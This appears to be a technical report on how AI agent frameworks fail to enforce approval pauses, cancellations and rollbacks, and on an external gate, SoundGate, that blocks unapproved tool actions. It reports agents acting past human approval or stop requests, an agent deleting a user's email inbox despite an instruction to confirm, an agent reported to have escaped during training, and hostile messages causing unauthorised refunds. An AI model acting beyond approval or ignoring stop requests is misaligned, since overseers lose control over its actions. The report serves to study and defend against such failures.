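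LangGraph's resume command has no such flag. Its documentation describes resuming from an earlier checkpoint both as creating a branch and as a replay. Khan answered a saved question with "yes", returned to the same checkpoint and answered "no". LangGraph stored the second answer but never used it, and followed the "yes" branch again. The proof doesn't justify this behavior, because the second answer differed from the first and so couldn't be a duplicate.

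The fault appeared in all five LangGraph releases that Khan tried, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9, and in all 80 live runs with two Claude models. In those runs, the agent ran its tool again with the original value after a person had changed the decision. LlamaIndex Workflows passed the test because the developer restores a separate copy of the snapshot for each answer. DBOS has a separate command for creating a fork, so nobody can mistake one for a retry.

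### Checkpoints that restore part of a run

A framework can follow its own rules for resuming and still restore too little. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent checkpoints into three types by what they cover.

| Type of checkpoint | Restores | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Framework state (LangGraph, CrewAI) | Conversation, progress and stored results | Files and running programs |
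| Workspace (Cline, Hermes) | Project files and some of the conversation or task history | Running programs and files elsewhere |
| Whole machine (E2B) | Files, memory and running programs | Framework data kept on other machines |

No type of restore returns the outside world to its earlier state, so a restored run can combine facts that were never true at the same time. For example, a coding agent might repair a vulnerable file, test it and note that the tests passed. If a rollback brings back the old file but keeps the note, the agent may submit the vulnerable version as tested. Cline, a coding agent, lets users restore files and task history separately, so they can create this mismatch even when the software works correctly.

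Wu and colleagues identify five causes of such failures:

- The checkpoint omits something the agent needs.
- The saved parts come from different moments.
- The outside world has changed, for instance because someone on a saved list of recipients has left the company.
- A repeated step gives a different result the second time.
- An effect survives, but the restored agent has no record of it.

They replayed 347 recorded tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs, and found such failures in every kind of design. The usual causes depended on what the checkpoint covered.

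If a system issues a refund but has no record of it, it may issue a second one when it resumes. An idempotency key may not prevent this, because a restored model writes the request again and may generate a new key. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence*, using Claude Code with the Qwen3-32B model and simulated services. All ten runs that went back to a checkpoint duplicated the transaction, compared with none of the ten that didn't. This is another reason for the surrounding software to choose the idempotency key and store it where a rollback can't erase it.

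Rollback can also make a used approval usable again, because the restored agent still holds the approval but has no record of using it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a server that checked only the approval's signature accepted both attempts at reuse, while one that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. Similarly, a smart card has to keep its count of PIN guesses through a power cut, so that an attacker can't reset the count by cutting the power. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend storing approvals outside the model's prompt, along with the number of times each has been used.

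Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action and, after a restore, using a second model to compare new requests with the log. If a request means the same as an earlier one, the agent would receive the recorded result. A request with a different meaning would need an explicit fork. They haven't built this system, and the second model could misjudge a request or be misled by a deceptive one.

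### Deleted text in the model's memory

An application can delete part of a conversation without deleting it from the model server. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation at every turn. If the application removes a rejected branch from the conversation but continues with the same cache, the removed text still influences the model.

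In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested an agent that had to send a sensitive document to an approved finance desk. A rejected branch had named a different recipient. The application deleted that branch, then asked the agent to finish the job. They tested seven openly available models with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters. That recipient's name arrived in a document, a tool's result or a user's message, with one of three strengths of wording, which gave 63 cases across the seven models.

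In 25 of the 63 cases, the agent sent the document to the wrong recipient, although the final request never contained that recipient's name. When Zhang and Yang rebuilt the cache from the remaining conversation and sent exactly the same request, the agent never made this error. All 25 errors also disappeared when they replaced only the unwanted name in the cached text with neutral words of the same length. A neutral mention of the recipient, without a command, was enough to cause the error in 7 of 21 cases.

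The overall failure rate, 25 of 63 cases, depends heavily on which models were tested, so it is not an estimate for agents in general. Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each failed in all nine of their cases, Granite-3.3-8B failed in six, Qwen2.5-14B failed in one, and the other three models never failed.

The fault also requires a session that keeps its cache after the application abandons a branch. Some serving software, such as vLLM, isn't affected because it reuses cached results only for text in the new request. Zhang and Yang list commercial services as unknown because they couldn't inspect those services' caches.

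The problem persists even with a proper rollback command. The team used LangGraph's own feature to return to an earlier checkpoint and confirmed that the branch was gone from LangGraph's records, but the agent still chose the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cases across five models. LangGraph doesn't control the model's cache and offers no guarantees about it. Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced the errors to 14 of 45.

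The reliable repair is to return the cache to the last accepted point by rebuilding it, cutting off the end or loading a saved copy. Zhang and Yang estimate that this takes about 0.1 seconds for one session, compared with 6.5 seconds to clear and refill the cache of a server with 64 users. The application must also clean up its own storage. Shah and Kathrotia point out that rejected turns can return from the session history, and that anything the branch wrote to the agent's long-term memory needs to be undone.

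### When a rollback is admissible

Even completely rolling back a step can be a mistake if later work has already used its result. Suppose an assistant searches three people's calendars for a free hour and sends invitations for one of the times it found, but the search turns out to have used an out-of-date calendar. A framework can roll back the search and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out, and the new results may not include the time they give.

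Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, distinguish a rollback that the software can perform from one that leaves the whole task consistent. Their system tests each possible restore point with four questions:

1. Can the system tell exactly which piece of work failed?
2. Had that piece reached a point where its results were complete?
3. Will redoing the work from there affect only that piece?
4. Do the rules for its effects allow a rollback?

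DART then checks whether any committed later work has used the output. In the calendar example, the invitations have used it, so DART blocks the rollback. If no such work has used the output, DART restores the latest point that passes its checks, to limit repeated work. In one set of form-filling tasks with later work already committed, restoring a LangGraph checkpoint failed every time. DART succeeded after repeating one action, while starting the task over repeated a median of 25.5 actions.

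Yang and colleagues audited 47 recoveries and found no unsafe rollback among the 35 that DART had allowed and no needless block among the 12 it had blocked. With so few cases, the true rate of unsafe rollbacks could be as high as about 8%. People also have to write the restore points and effect rules, and DART acts only on reported failures, so it wouldn't detect the out-of-date calendar by itself.

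When no restore point passes, DART starts the whole task again, which Yang and colleagues describe as always safe but wasteful. Restarting is safe only if repeating the task's effects does no harm, and restarting the calendar task would send a second set of invitations. Once a task has sent or paid something, it would be safer to leave the finished work in place and ask a person how to proceed, for example whether to cancel the old invitations before sending new ones.

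## How often these failures occur and whether outsiders can cause them

Khan's probes show that an action can take effect despite an approval pause, a cancellation or a timeout. To judge the risk, an organization also needs to know how often this happens in ordinary use and whether outsiders can cause it. The evidence on ordinary use is the weakest, because researchers have mostly studied benchmarks and bug reports rather than deployed products.

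### Live models and approval pauses

In a framework such as OpenAI's Agents SDK, one action runs while another is paused only if the model makes both calls in the same turn. Khan first measured how often models do this, using ten tasks that each had one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools. He ran every task 100 times per model. OpenAI's GPT-4o put the consequential call in the same turn as a lookup in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The rates varied widely by task. GPT-4o's was 75% on a clean-up task and zero on a transfer task, while Claude's was zero on the clean-up and 34% on the transfer.

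Three other models almost never combined the calls. To test whether this was caution, Khan removed the consequential tool and left only the lookups. GPT-4o still made both lookups together in 12 of 15 trials, but the other three models never did in 90 trials. He had reached all of them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and this route was apparently affecting the results. When he used a different provider, Llama 3.3 combined the calls in 8% of runs overall and in 90% of runs on the clean-up task. A business could therefore change its failure rate by switching providers, without changing its model. DeepSeek's low rate was probably genuine, since a newer DeepSeek model combined the calls in none of 975 runs on the company's own service.

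Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause trouble, 100 times each.

| Model | Runs in which the action happened during the pause | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 | 9% |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 | 0% |
| All four | 215 of 1,200 | 18% |

Every time a model issued the calls together, the action happened during the pause. The variation in the table therefore comes entirely from how often the models issued them together. GPT-4o did so 121 times out of 300 on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 times out of 300 on LangGraph.js.

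The 18% is not an estimate for ordinary products, partly because Khan picked the three worst tasks and partly because of how he laid out his workflow. The models had asked for a consequential action along with some lookups, but the workflow put the approval request and the consequential action on separate branches. LangGraph does hold an action that is placed after the approval step, so the test is a fair warning about workflows that run the two in parallel but a poor guide to those that require approval first.

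Newer models have also replaced the ones in the table. They may combine calls more or less often, and finding out would require a new measurement. The framework's part in the failure doesn't depend on which model is running.

### One step at a time, or both at once

Khan also recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose tasks he had not written. About one in seven of the two models' 431 turns with tool calls contained more than one call, and nearly all of those turns contained only lookups. An action that changed something appeared in 71 turns, never alongside a lookup.

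GPT-4o issued two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns that contained a change. This is more dangerous than issuing a change alongside a lookup. Claude never issued multiple changes together, but only 19 of its turns contained a change, so its true rate could be as high as about 15%.

By contrast, when Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that plainly called for two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it issued both in a single turn in all 500 runs. He chose the five tasks because they called for two actions, and he tested no other model on them.

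He concludes that the danger depends on the task, not on any tendency of the model to avoid doing two things at once. The benchmark supports this only partly. GPT-4o usually made its changes separately, even though the reference solutions require at least two changes in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. Perhaps the model is more likely to stop between actions in a conversation with a customer than when it follows a one-line instruction to deploy and notify. In any case, the framework doesn't force the model to make changes separately.

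An action that escapes the pause does harm mainly when the person would have refused. Suppose a shop's managers decide on 1,000 requests a day and reject 5% of them. If another change runs beside 17% of the requests, which was GPT-4o's rate on the benchmark, then about eight or nine rejections a day come after a related action has already happened:

1,000 × 0.17 × 0.05 = 8.5

On the other requests, the manager clicks Approve and has no reason to notice anything.

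### Hostile input

An attacker's requests are different, because a careful manager would reject nearly all of them. Almost every one that escapes the pause does harm.

Khan tested four models on hostile input, with 100 runs each. In 121 of the 400 runs, an unauthorised refund went through while the run was waiting for approval. The count was 95 for GPT-4o, 19 for Llama 3.3, 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

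In his abstract, he says hostile input causes the failure "deterministically", which is accurate for a version of the test in which a script replaced the model. With live models, the failure occurred anywhere from never to nearly always. Llama and Claude failed about as often as they had on the ordinary tasks, so only GPT-4o seems to have become much worse, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differed. The workflow also kept the same layout, with the approval beside the refund.

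All 400 runs used the same hostile message, so the low counts for Claude and Gemini don't show how those models would respond to someone who kept trying different messages. A shop shouldn't treat the low counts as evidence that it is protected.

The evidence that outsiders can cause timeouts is stronger, because Zhou and colleagues planted text that stalled safety checks without the agent having to obey it. Both results come from experiments, not from attacks on working services.

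### Thirteen public incidents

To find out whether real users had run into these failures, Khan searched the frameworks' public bug trackers. He found 13 reports that directly describe such a failure, across LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six are about work that ran again after a resume, five about several approval requests pending at once, and two about cancellations that didn't stop the work. The wider of his two searches also found 24 related reports that did not meet his definition.

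He treats 13 as a lower bound and does not calculate a rate from it, since nobody knows how many runs the reports came from. Most of the reports come from LangGraph's trackers, probably because many people use LangGraph and report bugs there.

The five reports about approvals are weaker evidence than the other eight. They describe answers going to the wrong request or a step running again, and none of the users reported that an action went ahead while they were deciding. This may seldom happen outside Khan's tests, or people may not recognise it when it does. For example, a manager who rejects a refund and later hears that the customer got an email about it will probably blame the email tool.

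Khan himself reported one more fault, which he left out of the count. When LangGraph crashed at exactly the same point while saving a checkpoint, a finished step ran again on one machine but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the repeated step on different operating systems. A fault like this can stay hidden on a developer's laptop and appear on the company's server.

### What surveys of bug reports count

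Surveys of bug reports cover many more failures but don't sort them by how the run ended. In *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,669 reports about five agent frameworks, filed between January 2023 and March 2026. Five engineers assigned each report one main cause and one main symptom. The team compared agent frameworks with deep-learning frameworks, the older libraries for building and training models, using a random sample of 1,000 reports from four of the five agent frameworks.

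| | Agent frameworks | Deep-learning frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: tasks running at the same time | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| Cause: an outside service or model fails, times out or lacks a feature | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Cause: faulty error handling | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| Symptom: the program hangs | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Symptom: the program crashes | 5.5% | 51.4% |
| Symptom: wrong or missing results | 76.0% | 24.3% |

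Abnormal exits probably account for some, but not all, of the 12.3% in the first two rows. The first row includes event streams that end too early, but also misunderstandings of how a framework runs tasks in parallel.

Zhu and colleagues labelled faulty error handling as the main cause of only one of the 1,000 reports, whereas mishandled errors led to most of the catastrophic failures in the storage systems that Yuan and colleagues studied. The difference is more likely due to labelling than to better error handling. If an outside service times out and the framework fails to handle the timeout, Zhu and colleagues count the report under the outside service.

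Faults in agent frameworks rarely cause a crash. They usually produce a wrong result or no result, so a test that looks only for crashes will miss most of them. An orphaned refund fits this pattern.

Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, examined 409 fixed bugs. They added symptom categories that earlier surveys lacked, including steps that run in an unexpected order and incomplete or wrong records of a run. The code that connects a framework to its models had the most bugs, about a quarter of the total, yet developers added a test with only 47% of the fixes there.

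Both surveys would miss LangGraph's open request about parallel approvals, which its maintainers filed as an enhancement. Zhu and colleagues count enhancements as feature requests, and Zhang and colleagues include only bugs with a confirmed fix. Behaviour that maintainers regard as part of the design won't appear in the bug statistics, however often it happens.

### Whether models honour an interruption

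After the framework correctly passes on an interruption, the model may still have to change course. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. They split each task into an opening request and a later message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. The agent first worked on the opening request alone. The team then replayed the run, delivered the later message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue.

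When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 38%. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral models completed 30% or fewer. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message.

The models clearly used the new information. Opus satisfied the final request in 91 of the 165 tasks with it, and would have done so in only 22 without it. But the comparison runs never received the later message, so they don't show how often the models would have succeeded with full instructions from the start. Some of the failures may be due to the difficulty of the websites rather than the interruption.

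An interruption seldom caused a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. This happened in one to five tasks per model, but in Sonnet's four cases, the agent took an average of nearly 22 extra actions and still failed.

None of these messages asked the agent to stop. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to such requests in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, as one of 16 kinds of risk. In 67 simulated scenarios, such as dispensing medication or moving goods in a warehouse, someone tells the agent to stop, pause or wait for a review while an operation is still queued. Another model then urges it to carry on, for example by citing a deadline. The agent passes if it stops changing things and waits for clearance. Each of 12 models went through every scenario twice, with different instructions about its authority each time.

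One of the study's four judging models found a failure in 12.3% of these runs on average. Most of that came from Llama 3.3, which failed 91% of the time. Without it, the average is about 5%. GLM-5.1 and the two Claude models had no failures. The same judge rated interruption the lowest of the 16 risks, and the study's main judge, GPT-5.4, also put it among the lower ones. Most of these models will stop when clearly told to, even under some pressure.

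The exact percentages are much less certain than the ranking. The judge that gave 12.3% for interruptions gave 84.7% for a related risk, being slow to act on a correction. GPT-5.4 placed that risk among the lower ones. People who reviewed a sample of 160 runs agreed with GPT-5.4 about 78% of the time and with each other 80% of the time.

The runs were also short, with at most four exchanges. In the four interruption failures that Jia and colleagues traced in detail, the agent went wrong only after its first two turns, under more pressure. Tests this short can't show how the same models behave several hours into a task, when the instruction to stop competes with a long history of work.

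### Two incidents in 2026

In September, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop an agent during training, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). The company then paused training, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

An earlier incident, in February, involved one user, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta. She had connected OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to her email and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and she had to run to the computer to stop it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of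 emails.

Yue thought the size of her inbox might have been the cause, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, the software compresses the earlier part, a step known as context compaction. An instruction to ask before acting can be lost in the process, and if nothing else enforces it, the agent carries on without asking.

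*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports about agents, describes another user whose agent lost track of its task after compaction and stopped early. There was no crash or warning, and the user could tell that the job was unfinished only by checking the chat history and the files.

Yue's instruction also differed from the approval gates in Khan's tests because it was only a sentence in the conversation, which the model had to remember and follow. A stop message sent through the same chat has a similar weakness, since the software must deliver it promptly and the model must follow it. Ending the program on the computer depends on neither, but it requires access to the computer.

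## Whether enforcement must sit outside the agent framework

At least one stop control failed in each of the six frameworks Khan tested. One response is for maintainers to repair each framework, so that developers get the fix with an ordinary update. The other is to leave the frameworks alone and send every effect through a separate gate, a program that allows or blocks it based on its own record of what people have approved, rejected and cancelled. Khan built such a gate, called SoundGate, and argues for it partly with a short proof.

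### The three-way argument

The proof concerns a step that contains both an action waiting for approval and another action that is ready to run, such as the $40 refund and the email about it. It makes two assumptions:

- Actions in the same step can run at the same time, and each takes effect independently.
- An approval pause stops only the action it guards, and nobody can answer the request until the step returns control to the program that started it.

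Under these assumptions, the email can reach its commit point before the manager can answer. A framework therefore has only three options. It can let the email go out during the pause. It can make the email wait within the step's own schedule, which runs the two actions in sequence and loses the speed of running them together. Or it can pass each effect through a separate component outside that schedule, which holds the email until there is a decision.

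This doesn't prove that the component has to be outside the framework. A framework could keep its own record of decisions and have each tool check it just before acting. Running the actions in sequence is also a legitimate design, although none of the tested frameworks does this.

Khan accepts both points and argues for a separate program on practical grounds. Maintainers would have to add a built-in component to every framework a company runs and keep it working in every release. A company can install a gate itself and keep it when the frameworks change.

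### How SoundGate decides

Before a tool acts, a wrapper around it sends SoundGate the run's ID, a key that names the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. The tool goes ahead only if the gate releases the action. The gate applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this key in this run, refuse.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
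4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

During a pause, the gate holds the refund while the agent continues with lookups, which don't go through the gate. If the manager rejects the refund, the agent can't get it released by resubmitting it under the same key. If LangGraph reruns the step after an approved refund, the second request has the same key and the gate blocks it. Requests from a worker thread that outlives a cancelled run must also go through the gate, which blocks them. The frameworks still have the same faults, but the gate keeps those faults from causing unwanted actions.

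None of these rules connects the email to the refund. The gate holds the email only if the developer has marked it as needing approval, and the manager must then reject both actions or cancel the run. If the developer marked only refunds, the email would still go out during the pause.

If a developer generates a new key for every attempt, the gate can't detect a repeat. If two different actions share a key, the gate refuses the second, which is at least a visible error.

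The rule against repeats can also prevent a refund from being sent at all. If the tool crashes after the gate releases the refund but before the tool contacts the payment provider, the gate blocks the retry, so someone has to look for these unsent refunds.

### Results with live models

Without the gate, an action escaped the pause in 215 of Khan's 1,200 live runs on LangGraph, compared with none with the gate. In the 400 runs with a hostile message, the gate reduced escaped refunds from 121 to zero.

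These zeros mostly confirm that the gate works as designed. It held every consequential action and the test then rejected them all, so a gate that refused everything would have scored just as well. Another test checked whether the gate lets legitimate work through. GPT-4o attempted 20 retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with and without the gate. In the runs with the gate, the test approved every write immediately, and all 20 writes went through. The gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write, and at most 3.3, to tasks that typically took about 37 seconds.

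With only 20 writes, the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as about 14%. The gated and ungated agents scored differently on eight tasks, but the gated agent did better on three of them. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models, which seems right because the gate refused nothing.

The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript and doesn't change the framework's code. It blocked every failure found in the six frameworks, and it also worked on Temporal, the durable-execution engine. Khan acknowledges that finding every tool in a real product that needs wrapping takes more work than writing the wrapper.

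### What the proofs cover

Khan formally verified a simplified model of the rules in the gate's core. One proof covers requests that arrive one at a time. For small numbers of runs and keys, a model checker tried every order of requests, decisions and cancellations and found no violation in about 75 million distinct states. Another proof extends the result to any number of runs and keys.

A correct model doesn't guarantee correct code, so Khan ran the same 12 million random operations through the model and the real program. The two agreed every time, which means the true rate of disagreement on operations like these is probably below one in four million. A separate tool checked the real code with two threads competing to use it. This testing is strong, but it doesn't prove that the program matches the model, and it doesn't cover the operating system or standard code libraries.

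The work found two real bugs, both of which Khan fixed. In one, if an agent resubmitted a held action but marked it as not needing approval, the gate would release it, and a later approval would release it again. In the other, a late rejection left an action recorded as both released and rejected.

### Every effect has to go through the gate

The guarantee applies only if every tool action must pass through the gate, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. If a developer forgets to wrap the email tool, the agent can still send email during a pause, and the gate will have no record of it.

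Khan offers a program that searches the code for unwrapped tools, but it can miss calls the code assembles at runtime and calls inside other companies' libraries. A stronger method is to have the operating system block the tool's network access to everything except the gate. The forgotten email tool then fails with an error on first use, and a developer can fix it. But a confined tool can't reach the payment provider even after an approval, so a working product would presumably need a trusted program to make the call for it.

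Blocking the network doesn't stop a tool from writing to a shared file that another program acts on. In a separate test, an unwrapped tool got out through all three local routes Khan tried, until he added further operating-system restrictions that blocked them. These methods work only on Linux. On other systems, his version of the gate depends on developers wrapping every tool.

### When the gate is down

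A gate that every effect depends on is also a new point of failure. Khan requires the wrapper to refuse the action if it can't reach the gate, because failing open would let an outage bypass every approval. In his tests, the tool did not act when the gate had never started or had crashed partway through a session.

The gate must also keep its decisions across restarts, or an agent could repeat old refunds after a crash. It can save each decision to disk before answering, but doing so raised the median response time to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. It doesn't save actions still waiting for approval, so the agent has to submit those again. If a record in the middle of the file is damaged, the gate won't start until an operator repairs the file.

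An absent manager can stall the work, as can an outage. A separate timer can send a rejection when a request has waited too long. In a test, the gate also refused an approval that arrived after the timer's rejection.

Khan also ran three copies of the gate together. When he killed the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a repeat of an action released before the crash. That was a single trial on one machine, and his proofs don't cover the software that keeps the copies in agreement.

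### REMIT and duplicate approvals

REMIT, the repair in *Resume Means Resume*, sits between LangGraph and the database where LangGraph saves its progress. It addresses the fault in which 16 processes answered one approval and caused 16 refunds.

Khan's first version claimed the approval when LangGraph saved the manager's answer. When two processes competed for the approval, both still carried out the action, and the one that lost the claim received its error afterwards. LangGraph saves the answer in the background while it runs the approved step, so a refusal at that point comes too late to prevent the action.

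The second version claims the approval earlier, when LangGraph loads the paused run. REMIT adds a row to the shared database, which accepts only one such row for each approval. The action then happened once in each of ten trials on each of two databases, and the process that failed to add the row stopped before running the step. The result was the same in ten trials with the processes on separate machines.

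Khan had already seen this pattern in LangGraph's other resume fault, where a new answer to an old question has no effect. Storing the new answer separately didn't help, but changing what LangGraph read before it chose a branch did. A component can block an action only if the framework checks it before starting the action. For both faults, that mattered more than whether the component was part of the framework.

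REMIT's protection against duplicate approvals is off by default. When it is on, viewing a paused run would use up the run's approval unless the viewer set a special flag, because LangGraph loads a run the same way for viewing as for resuming. LangGraph's maintainers could fix this by making the framework indicate whether it is loading a run to view it or to resume it. The protection also relies on Python code that the project's proofs don't cover, so the evidence that it works comes from tests.

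### Binding an approval to the exact action

SoundGate receives a key for each action but not the action's details. If the key is "refund-order-1182", a manager could approve $40 and the tool could then refund $400 under the same key.

One remedy is to compute the key from the action's full details, so that any change produces a different key. But a model that resumes from a checkpoint may reword the email, and the gate would then treat the repeat as a new action. A safer design would keep a stable key for recognising repeats and a separate fingerprint of the details the person approved.

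*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes such a fingerprint for coding agents. In many of these products, the agent writes the summary that the user approves, so an agent under an attacker's control can describe a harmful command as harmless. In Weng's design, a trusted program outside the agent shows the user what the real command does, and the approval is tied to a fingerprint of that command. The prototype blocked all three attempts to swap the command after approval.

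Explaining commands to people proved much harder. The prototype flagged 90% of 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, but about two-thirds of those flags meant only that it couldn't tell what the command did. It also asked for approval on 95.9% of 28,798 examples of normal use, a higher rate than for the abuses. A user who gets that many prompts will probably stop reading them. Trusting more programs would reduce the prompts but let more abuses through, and every abuse the prototype missed used a program it already trusted. The design also depends on complete mediation, which Weng assumes but did not build.

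*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which each permission covers one exact action and expires when used. The system also checks the authority for each part of a request separately, so permission to set a payment's amount does not include permission to choose its recipient.

An unchanged command can still do something the person didn't approve. Suppose a manager approves deleting all orders marked "test" when there are three, but there are thirty by the time the command runs. A fingerprint of the command wouldn't detect the problem, because the command is the same. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem stale consent and argues that an approval should cover the effect. Its system, EffectGuard, does a dry run of risky actions to find out what they would change.

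### Poor decisions and actions in several stages

A gate enforces a manager's decision even if it is a bad one. SoundGate checks that each decision comes from someone who holds a secret key, but it can't detect whether the manager was tired, misled or clicking Approve out of habit.

Reviewing actions one at a time can also hide their combined effect. A manager might approve copying a customer list to a shared folder and later approve making that folder public. Each request looks reasonable, but together they publish the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even with a full log, a reviewer must piece such a sequence together. It proposes a ledger that shows the reviewer what the pending action would cause, given what the agent has already done.

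Some actions also have more than one commit point. A shop may reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later. SoundGate treats these as two actions. If the manager approves the reservation but rejects the collection, the money stays reserved until someone releases it, because the gate cannot undo the first stage. Khan suggests attaching the approval to the stage that nobody can reverse, here the collection.

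### The case for repairing the frameworks

Frameworks passed some of Khan's tests, which is good evidence that their maintainers can build sound controls when they choose to. Three of the frameworks save the results of finished work so that they don't repeat it after an approval, and the OpenAI SDK rejects timeouts it can't enforce.

A framework can also do things that a gate can't. SoundGate can stop a cancelled tool from sending an email, but it can't stop the tool's calculations or return control to a caller that is still waiting after a deadline. The framework also tracks which actions share a step, so it could hold an email because a refund in the same step needs approval, even if nobody had marked emails as risky.

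Fixes within agent frameworks have been slow and uneven, however, as LangGraph's history of resume faults shows. Khan recommends durable-execution engines such as Temporal for new systems, but these engines still need an added check to hold neighbouring actions during an approval pause.

A company that uses one framework and can test each update may do better with a native fix, if one exists, because it avoids running an extra service. A gate makes more sense for a company that runs several frameworks or can't wait for their maintainers, and whose agents can move money or delete data. The company can start by wrapping only the tools that do those things and blocking every other route to the same accounts and databases.
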